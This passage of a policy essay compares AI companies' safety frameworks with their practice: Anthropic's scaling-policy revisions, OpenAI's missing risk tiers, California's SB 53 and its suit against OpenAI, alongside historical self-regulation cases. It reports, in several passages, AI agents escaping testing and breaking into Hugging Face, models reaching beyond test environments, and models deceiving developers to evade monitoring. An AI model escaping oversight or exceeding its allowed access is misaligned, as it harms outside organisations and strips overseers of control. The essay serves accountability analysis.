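| Tests every three months | Finished the latest tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Specified tasks for testing autonomy | Used different tasks, which it thought were better, without first amending the policy | Stopped fixing the tests in advance |
| Close to the best available techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Left out some basic ones in some tests, such as having the model reason step by step | Began tracking these gaps |
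| Tests designed around a sixfold buffer | Did not design the tests in one area to establish the buffer | Replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates |

The three-day delay was trivial, but the last two lapses could have weakened the whole scheme. Testing at fourfold intervals was safe only if the buffer was larger than fourfold, and a test that doesn't elicit a model's full capabilities will detect dangerous ones late. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the models of 2024, but no outsider had checked the judgement or the list of lapses.

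The admissions count in Anthropic's favour because they show that somebody compared its practice with the text and thought the differences needed explaining. The remedies are less reassuring because, in three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had done. It gave sensible reasons, namely that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure the buffer with confidence. It also kept its central promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but a company that relaxes its rules after breaching them can return to compliance without changing its practice.

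### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The same web page set out non-binding plans for the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic intended to control who could use a model with looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, examine suspicious activity more closely afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks. It also planned dozens of security measures, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to the model weights.

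On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its previous model had not needed these safeguards, but that it had begun preparing because it expected that one of its next models might need them. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ASL-2 rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written just before the launch, cites a TIME report that evaluators had found Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons.

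Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. It explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that its policy also required them when it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. The company therefore had to prove that the safeguards were unnecessary before it could leave them out, whereas NASA's managers had wanted proof that the Challenger launch was unsafe before they would stop it.

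This is fairly good evidence that the rule governed Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic had planned the safeguards long before the launch, and it developed new classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. But adding these safeguards was less of a burden than a pause would have been. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had met the ASL-3 standard at "reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added protections against biological misuse to new models as a precaution, so Anthropic might have done something similar without this policy.

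Anthropic had also loosened the policy twice in the weeks before the launch. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, but on the web page it mentioned only the new promise.

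The other change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch, with version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The threats covered by ASL-3 security had always excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights.

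Both points are reasonable, but one employee who leaked the weights could give many people an unguarded copy, so the argument depends on such a leak being very unlikely. Nothing in the stated reasons was new in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made the change months earlier. It may have examined the footnote closely only when it was about to certify that it met the standard, or it may have found that it could not meet the old wording in time. Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the old wording. It did publish a marked-up copy showing the change.

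### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For its own models, it promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised to publish a safety roadmap, whose contents it described as public goals rather than hard commitments.

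An appendix still contains promises to delay development, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Even for these models, whether Anthropic must delay development depends on its competitors.

| Anthropic's position | Its promise in 2023 | Its promise in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
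| It has a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

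The last row describes the situation that worried Anthropic. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that concerns Anthropic's own judgement more than its rivals. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure.

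Outsiders have little way to check that. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous version of Opus, so it had little to gain from a biased answer in this case.

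Karnofsky's account points to a real flaw in rules of this kind. The more a finding would hurt a company, the more reason the company has to avoid it. The plants in Gujarat similarly had reason to choose auditors who would pass them, but the regulator responded by changing who chose the auditors and kept the pollution limits. Anthropic could likewise have kept the pause and let someone independent decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

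Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cited competition, telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. In its announcement, Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

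Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the requirements at higher levels. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise such security by a given date, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, because a company can stop training a model it cannot protect.

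### The critics' case

Gallagher considers Anthropic's retreat the most important of her cases, though not the worst, because it shows a kind of failure that current laws cannot address. She calls the original policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made. She also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, and they argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. In their view, even a company originally motivated by safety would have to behave like one that put profit first.

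The 2023 text supports the critics on one point. Anthropic had already considered competition at the time, and the footnote about other companies' models explicitly rejected it as an excuse. By 2026, under version 3.0, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must publish its analysis of the competition.

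Gallagher thinks the original requirements failed because they applied to Anthropic alone, not because they were wrong. Kaplan gives a similar explanation but draws a different conclusion. Gallagher wants outsiders to set and enforce minimum standards for every company. Anthropic also says it wants governments to act, but in the meantime it has stopped promising to pause on its own.

### How open the change was

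Accused of abandoning its promise, Anthropic replied that it had done so openly. It had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, so it could have written weak safeguards for them and claimed to comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to admit the problem before reaching those levels.

Anthropic changed the text of its policy and explained the decision at length on the day the change took effect. This was more open than OpenAI's narrow reading of its own rule for GPT-5.3-Codex or xAI's claim of an unwritten exception for a coding model. Such openness is valuable because it helps people respond to the change, but it doesn't restore the protection lost by anyone who had relied on Anthropic to stop at a dangerous threshold.

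The account was also much less complete on the details. Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. A reader of Anthropic's account could have identified 28 of them. Anthropic hinted at another 31 without making their direction or substance clear, and did not identify the remaining 27 at all. Zhu's strict measure counts both of these groups as silent changes, which gives 58 of 86 (67%). His lenient measure counts only the 27 (31%). For the October 2024 rewrite, which came with a detailed changelog, the lenient figure was only 15%.

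Of the 86 changes, 26 were new commitments. Anthropic strengthened 4 of the other 60 and weakened, removed or moved the remaining 56. It did not identify its removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards in future. It also moved commitments on security audits to a separate document about its legal duties, without saying in its announcement where they had gone. Version 3.0 is one of the few revisions for which Anthropic has not published a marked-up copy, though readers needed one most for this version.

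These omissions may not have been deliberate. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, and the announcement's writers may have concentrated on the main ideas. Either way, the defence that openly changing a promise is better than quietly bending it applies well to the pause but less well to dozens of smaller commitments.

### Moving thresholds and outside review

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and explained each revision in its version history. As of mid-November, the history listed nothing newer than version 3.4. Some changes added oversight. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now has to be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists,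 whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. But the new threshold covers weapons that would cause harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

The change with the widest effect concerns the threshold for AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if overall AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined effect of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, for a combined effect of 9 × 9 = 81.

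Anthropic decided that if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged, this would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. The same definition also determines which models are "highly capable". The remaining promises to delay and the automatic requirement for an outside review of a Risk Report apply only to those models. Even for them, the review is automatic only if Anthropic has removed so much from the public version of the report that readers could not judge its conclusions.

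Anthropic requires that reviewers have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on such work. They can publish their disagreements, but not confidential information. Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among reviewers, which makes it easier to find suitable experts but may mean that nobody outside the company reads all of it.

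The policy also calls for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. This is the closest thing in the policy to an independent test of compliance, but it does not assess whether the models are safe. Anthropic did not promise to publish the result, and the policy's version history listed no completed review as of mid-November 2026.

Some of the newer promises are easier to check. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026, within the six-month limit. In April it announced that it had met two of its roadmap goals, which it had set about five weeks earlier. One was only to launch some ambitious security research projects, and the other was to write an internal report.

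### The pauses of summer 2026

In a post of 31 August 2026, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks used in training) for several weeks. Version 3.4 of the policy required neither step, because its promises to delay depend on a model's capability and on what competitors are doing. Anthropic had added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. That commits it only to considering a pause, and an outsider could hardly ever show that it had failed to do so.

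These pauses probably slowed Anthropic's progress on its models somewhat, so they are evidence that it will sometimes put safety first without a rule. But they are weaker evidence than they might seem, because Anthropic had recently disclosed that its models had reached beyond their test environments, and a company that cared only about its reputation and legal liability might have stopped the same work. OpenAI had also slowed its training that summer, so Anthropic risked falling less far behind its competitors than if it had stopped alone.

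Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause might not have covered models that reached outside systems during testing. The company tied the pause to tests of a model's capabilities and did not foresee this behavior during the tests. Managers who are free to use their judgement can respond to dangers the rules don't mention, and the benefit of any harm they prevent remains even if they are less careful the next year.

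A voluntary pause offers much less assurance about the future. Anthropic decided how much work to stop and when to resume, without having to meet any published condition first. Its staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. An employee could have reported continued training without the required safeguards as a breach of the 2023 text, but under version 3.4, an employee who thinks the company should have paused usually has no breach to report, even if the argument for pausing is good.

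The policy offers one way to make it harder for Anthropic to drop a voluntary practice unnoticed. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or disclose any noteworthy change, usually in the next report. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, and the next is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic describes its new limits on risky training in that report, it can still abandon them, but it will have to tell the public.

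## Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking safety rules they wrote themselves. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lets each company decide most of what its framework contains but requires the company to follow it. No court had ruled on such a case by late November 2026, so the law's reach is still uncertain.

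### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties apply to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group took in over $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

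- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or assault, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the dangers of using its models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must explain how it approaches outside testing, but it could apparently say that it seldom uses any.

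When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, including their results. It can do this in a system card. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not cover conduct. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an honest and reasonable misreading of the Preparedness Framework might have excused what OpenAI said about its compliance, but not a failure to apply a safeguard that the framework required.

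Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to all these duties, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### What outsiders can check in California

| What the company must produce | Who sees it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Its framework | The public | Whether it exists and addresses all ten subjects |
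| A report on each new model, by the release date | The public | Whether it gives the results of the tests that the framework calls for |
| A justification for each material change to the framework | The public | Whether it appeared in time and whether the reasons are convincing |
| Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nothing, because the summaries are exempt from public records law |
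| A report on each critical safety incident, within 15 days | The same office | Only anonymised, combined information, once a year from 2027 |

The public can therefore learn the most about released models and the least about what happens inside the company, which is where OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. The state may not hear of every escape either. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer might have no duty under the law to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

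California also has no inspectors at AI companies like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had at reactors, so it relies partly on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, including by not following its own framework. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This second ground is useful when a framework is vague, because they can report the danger even if the company has broken none of its own rules. Employees in other roles have to rely on an older whistleblower law.

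### Europe, New York and Illinois

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Union already had comparable rules in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, as Zhu explains. They must attach a changelog to each update, stating how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare successive versions even if a company replaces the text on its website, but the public still depends on what the company publishes.

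New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write and publish themselves, so outsiders can compare a company's framework with its public conduct, much as in California. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days California allows, and a new state office will assess them and publish a yearly report.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor could examine internal records that the public, and in most cases the state, would not otherwise see. How much outsiders learn will depend on who chooses the auditor and how much of the findings is published. The industrial plants in Gujarat also had compulsory yearly audits, but those audits hid much of the pollution until the experiment.

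### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the new laws by writing a second document alongside its existing framework. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the new framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which Zhu notes is almost the wording of SB 53 with a changelog added. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them, so readers cannot check the changes it describes.

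OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, the company promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also promises to assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each kind, and each tier has its own safeguards.

A company may have good reasons to keep its voluntary framework separate from the one the law requires. Regulators want particular subjects covered in a particular order, while engineers need a text that fits how they work. But a company could also put its firmest promises in the voluntary document and its most cautious wording in the legal one, then argue that only the legal one is enforceable. SB 53 gives the state some grounds to contest that argument. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational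 protocols" for handling catastrophic risk, which is broad enough that a court might include both documents. The law also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four kinds of risk.

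OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it said was still the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements".

In this reply, OpenAI treats the Frontier Governance Framework as a guide to what it already does. But the framework commits OpenAI to assigning the tiers, and OpenAI did not say whether it had done so. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its framework. It may also have broken SB 53's requirement to publish the results of its assessments if it assigned the tiers but left them out of the system cards. The law lets companies withhold sensitive details, but they generally have to describe what they removed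 and why.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that its existing ratings served the same purpose as tiers. It had already rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and a tier would have added little. The argument is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. SB 53 names loss of control as a danger. It does not name harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could argue that the law does not cover a promise to rate it.

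The allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on how to read an ambiguous sentence, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. The omission suggests that OpenAI's staff rated models under the Preparedness Framework and that the legal document had little effect on what they published. One omission could have been an oversight in applying a new document, but an oversight is less likely after three releases, especially since the same group had accused OpenAI of breaking the same law in February.

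Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project, the penalty might be small. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so four missing tiers in each of three system cards could count as three violations or twelve, for a maximum penalty of $3 million or $12 million.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims the state thinks are true but has not yet proved.

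The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed the protections it builds into its public models, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but its opening pages do not name those policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the complaint cites the Preparedness Framework's call for continuous monitoring.

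The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to An ninh Thủ đô's account of the complaint, *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

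The state accuses the company of ignoring its own safety policies. The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, both older than SB 53, which also seems to fit the accusation. The state would have to prove different things under each of the three laws.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state must show** | The company broke its framework, misled people about it, or failed to publish or report what the law requires | The company used an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | The conduct harmed a community or many people, and the harm outweighs its social value |
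| **Importance of the framework's wording** | Often decisive | Matters if the state claims that the company misled people | Slight |
| **What the state can seek** | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, repayment and $2,500 per violation from each defendant | An order to end the nuisance |

Under the older laws, the state does not have to prove that OpenAI broke a particular sentence in a framework, which could be difficult because OpenAI worded some of them loosely. The state can also ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a penalty. The fixed penalties may be modest. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

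SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so the attorney general could still invoke it alongside them in the case. The state could also raise a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful practice.

The older laws are also hard to apply. Judges have long experience with misleading advertisements and polluted rivers, but they have rarely had to decide how much risk is acceptable in testing an AI model, or whether a break-in at one company is a public nuisance. The state will also have to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading when it made them, not just that its controls later failed.

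OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI labs had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company took misalignment seriously and had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it since the break-in. In an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he listed detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

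Other companies' incidents may help OpenAI argue that the problem was hard to prevent with the methods of the time, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI told the public its testing was better controlled than it was. In September, Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to produce internal records, which might show whether staff knew of the policies and what happened when someone broke them.

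The case had not moved past the filing by late November. IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on any of the allegations as of 17 November. A few days later, a Reuters report in The Standard, *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, covered Bonta's weekly newsletter, which only repeated his accusations.

### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

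A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. A single unmonitored run would break the promise "we will monitor every training run", so a developer's lawyers might prefer "we will monitor training as appropriate", which is almost impossible to break. Several Canadian chemical companies balked at signing a one-page code in 1979 because they similarly feared liability.

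Higher penalties would not remove the problem, because they would give companies more reason to keep their promises but also more reason to weaken them. SB 53 only slightly limits this weakening. A company cannot drop any of the ten subjects, but it can weaken what it promises on them as long as it publicly justifies material changes. The law does not stop a company from abandoning a pledge to pause development, as Anthropic did less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave other reasons for that change, and there is no evidence that fear of liability contributed to it.

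So far, the law does not seem to have made frameworks weaken faster. Stelling and colleagues had already found phrases such as "may consider" in most frameworks in 2025. In the revisions that Zhu compared, 78% of the material changes to existing commitments before 2026 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The figure for revisions since then is 72%. But this covers only twelve revisions, and it would not show whether companies have begun to word new promises more cautiously.

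The duty to justify changes has not made revisions noticeably easier to follow either. On Zhu's strict measure, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five revisions afterwards. These figures exclude xAI, which published no accounts of its revisions. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect, and it may not have covered all of the later ones, which include one by Naver, a South Korean company.

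The wording of the law may be part of the problem, because a justification has to explain why a framework changed but does not have to list every change. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. He tested the idea on a small update to Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, but two of them were not clear from Anthropic's two written summaries alone.

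Lawmakers could deal with vague promises by writing the thresholds and tests into the law. The main argument against this is that AI changes too quickly. Within about a year, Anthropic had replaced some of the tests it specified in 2023 because it thought it had found better ones. A legislature could have taken much longer, and companies would have had to run outdated tests in the meantime. California's lawmakers had doubts even about their own definition of a frontier model, and told the state's Department of Technology to review it every year, along with the definitions of the companies covered.

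This is a good argument for letting companies choose and revise their tests, but a weaker one for letting them judge their own compliance, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it chose without deciding which ones it should use. But an auditor would have much less to check if the company had promised only to test "as appropriate".

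## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Vague wording makes a promise hard to audit, but some of the worst departures were from clear rules, such as the ban on operators sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom. The table compares who wrote each rule, who could see a departure and what consequences those responsible faced. Its fifth column classifies the departures by the five ways practice can differ from a written rule: people ignore the rule, waive it, reinterpret it, rewrite it or follow only its letter.

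| Case | Who wrote the rule | Who could see a departure | What a departure cost | How text and practice parted | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care, 1990s** | The chemical manufacturers' association | The company itself and, from 1996, a committee of the association | Private urging | Some members apparently ignored the pollution code or followed only its letter | Researchers' analysis of federal data |
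| **Chemical distributors, 1990s** | The distributors' association | Outside auditors | Expulsion, and possibly lost customers | Some companies refused audits; nobody has documented a wider gap | Compulsory audits |
| **Peach Bottom, 1980s** | INPO and the utility | INPO's visiting teams and people on the shifts | A bad grade, then a shutdown costing about $250 million | Operators ignored procedures | Contractors who went to the regulator |
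| **Challenger, 1986** | NASA | NASA's managers and the contractor's engineers | Nothing before the accident | Managers waived and reinterpreted launch rules | The accident and a presidential inquiry |
| **Investment banks, 2004–2008** | The SEC, for banks that chose to join | SEC staff | Little, for the staff who skipped steps | Bear Stearns met rules that did not protect it; the SEC ignored some of its own procedures | The bank's collapse and an inspector general's audit |
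| **xAI's dishonesty limit, 2025** | xAI | Anyone who compared the test score with the limit | Bad publicity | xAI claimed an unwritten exception and later dropped the limit | A test score above the limit |
| **Google's Deep Think, 2026** | Google | Google's staff; outsiders saw only performance scores | Bad publicity | Disputed: Google says it ran further safety tests | A watchdog's questions |
| **OpenAI, 2026** | OpenAI | Its staff and readers of its system cards | Bad publicity and possible court penalties | It read one safeguard narrowly and allegedly ignored a promise to assign risk tiers; it says it complied with the law | Its system cards and the Hugging Face break-in |
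| **Anthropic, 2023–2026** | Anthropic | Its staff and anyone who compared versions | Bad publicity | It missed some requirements and rewrote the rules | Its own announcements and a line-by-line comparison |

Most departures from the written rules had few consequences for the people responsible until there was a disaster or a scandal. The distributors are the clearest exception. The AI cases also differ from the others in that most of the known complaints concern things anyone can read, such as a score, a missing section or an altered sentence. Much less is known about conduct inside the companies, and a good deal of what is known emerged only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

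### Display without intent to comply

Some organisations may adopt a rule only for show. Responsible Care's pollution code fits this explanation best, since the companies that joined were dirtier than their peers and improved no faster. The display also seems to have worked. Andrew King and Michael Barnett studied how far other chemical companies' share prices fell in the days after an accident at one company. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that these losses became much smaller after the programme began. King worried that such programmes might gain "undue credence" with regulators and others who have a stake in an industry's conduct.

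Even in Responsible Care, though, companies under the same code had different intentions. Nash reports that researchers who visited 16 mid-sized members in 1995 sorted them into four groups. "Drifters" had done little more than document their existing practices, and "promoters" used the programme mainly to advertise a good record. "Adopters" had involved product managers and designers as well as environmental staff, while "leaders" had committed significant resources and put senior managers in charge.

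The explanation fits most of the other cases badly. NASA's managers held the required reviews and kept records that later incriminated them. Bear Stearns held far more cash than its supervisors required. Anthropic built new safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. xAI's limit on dishonesty fits the explanation better, because the company released a model that scored well above the limit about a week after publishing the limit. But a later xAI model scored just below the limit, so the limit may have had some influence.

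### Gradual drift

The Challenger case is the model for this explanation, because reviewers accepted slightly more damage to the seals after each safe return. Sleeping on duty may have become normal at Peach Bottom in a similar way, but that is a guess.

Drift requires time and repetition, and most of the AI cases had neither. xAI departed from its limit almost at once. OpenAI chose its narrow reading of the rule on misalignment safeguards at the first launch the rule might have covered. Anthropic's policy loosened in steps, in October 2024, spring 2025 and February 2026, and each step may have made the next easier to accept. But Anthropic decided on each change and gave reasons for it, whereas drift happens without a decision.

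Drift may also be harder to see at AI companies. The Rogers Commission could trace it at NASA because it had years of memos and could question the people who wrote them. The public has had no comparable view of an AI developer's records, though California's suit against OpenAI may provide one.

### Competition that punishes the company that complies

Lenox (2003) argues in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that if a company spends money on protecting outsiders and gets nothing in return, rivals with lower costs will undercut it and eventually drive it out of the market. Self-regulation can therefore survive only if something, such as a boycott, a lawsuit or the threat of new laws, makes the harm costly to the company that causes it.

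Anthropic made a version of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework has a clause that applies if competitors release dangerous models without comparable safeguards. The argument also fits Responsible Care, whose members seem to have neglected the costly pollution code while taking more care to prevent accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the summer of 2026, when neither had to slow down alone.

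Competition does not explain Peach Bottom, where the utility had few competitors and would not have lost any customers by keeping its operators awake. At NASA, the pressure came largely from the number of flights it had promised. A broader explanation is that people depart from rules when following them has disadvantages, whoever imposes those disadvantages. This covers NASA too, but it is so broad that it predicts little, since organisations also follow some rules despite the disadvantages.

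Competition can also strengthen a code, as it did among the chemical distributors, whose customers wanted proof of compliance. Its effect depends on whether buyers can tell which companies comply and whether they care.

### Rules written ahead of the science

Some rules require knowledge that nobody has yet. Anthropic promised tests designed around a sixfold safety buffer before anyone could measure the buffer with confidence. OpenAI required a halt at the Critical level without having defined the safeguards that would end it, and it had no robust test for the kind of autonomy at issue in its February dispute. The explanation also fits the SEC's liquidity rule, which was based on the assumption that a bank could always borrow against good collateral. It partly fits NASA, whose engineers could not calculate how a cold seal would behave.

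A lack of better science does not explain departures from rules that anyone could have applied. The SEC did not need better science to finish inspecting a bank before admitting it, and xAI had a number to compare with its limit. OpenAI could have put risk tiers in its system cards if it had assigned them.

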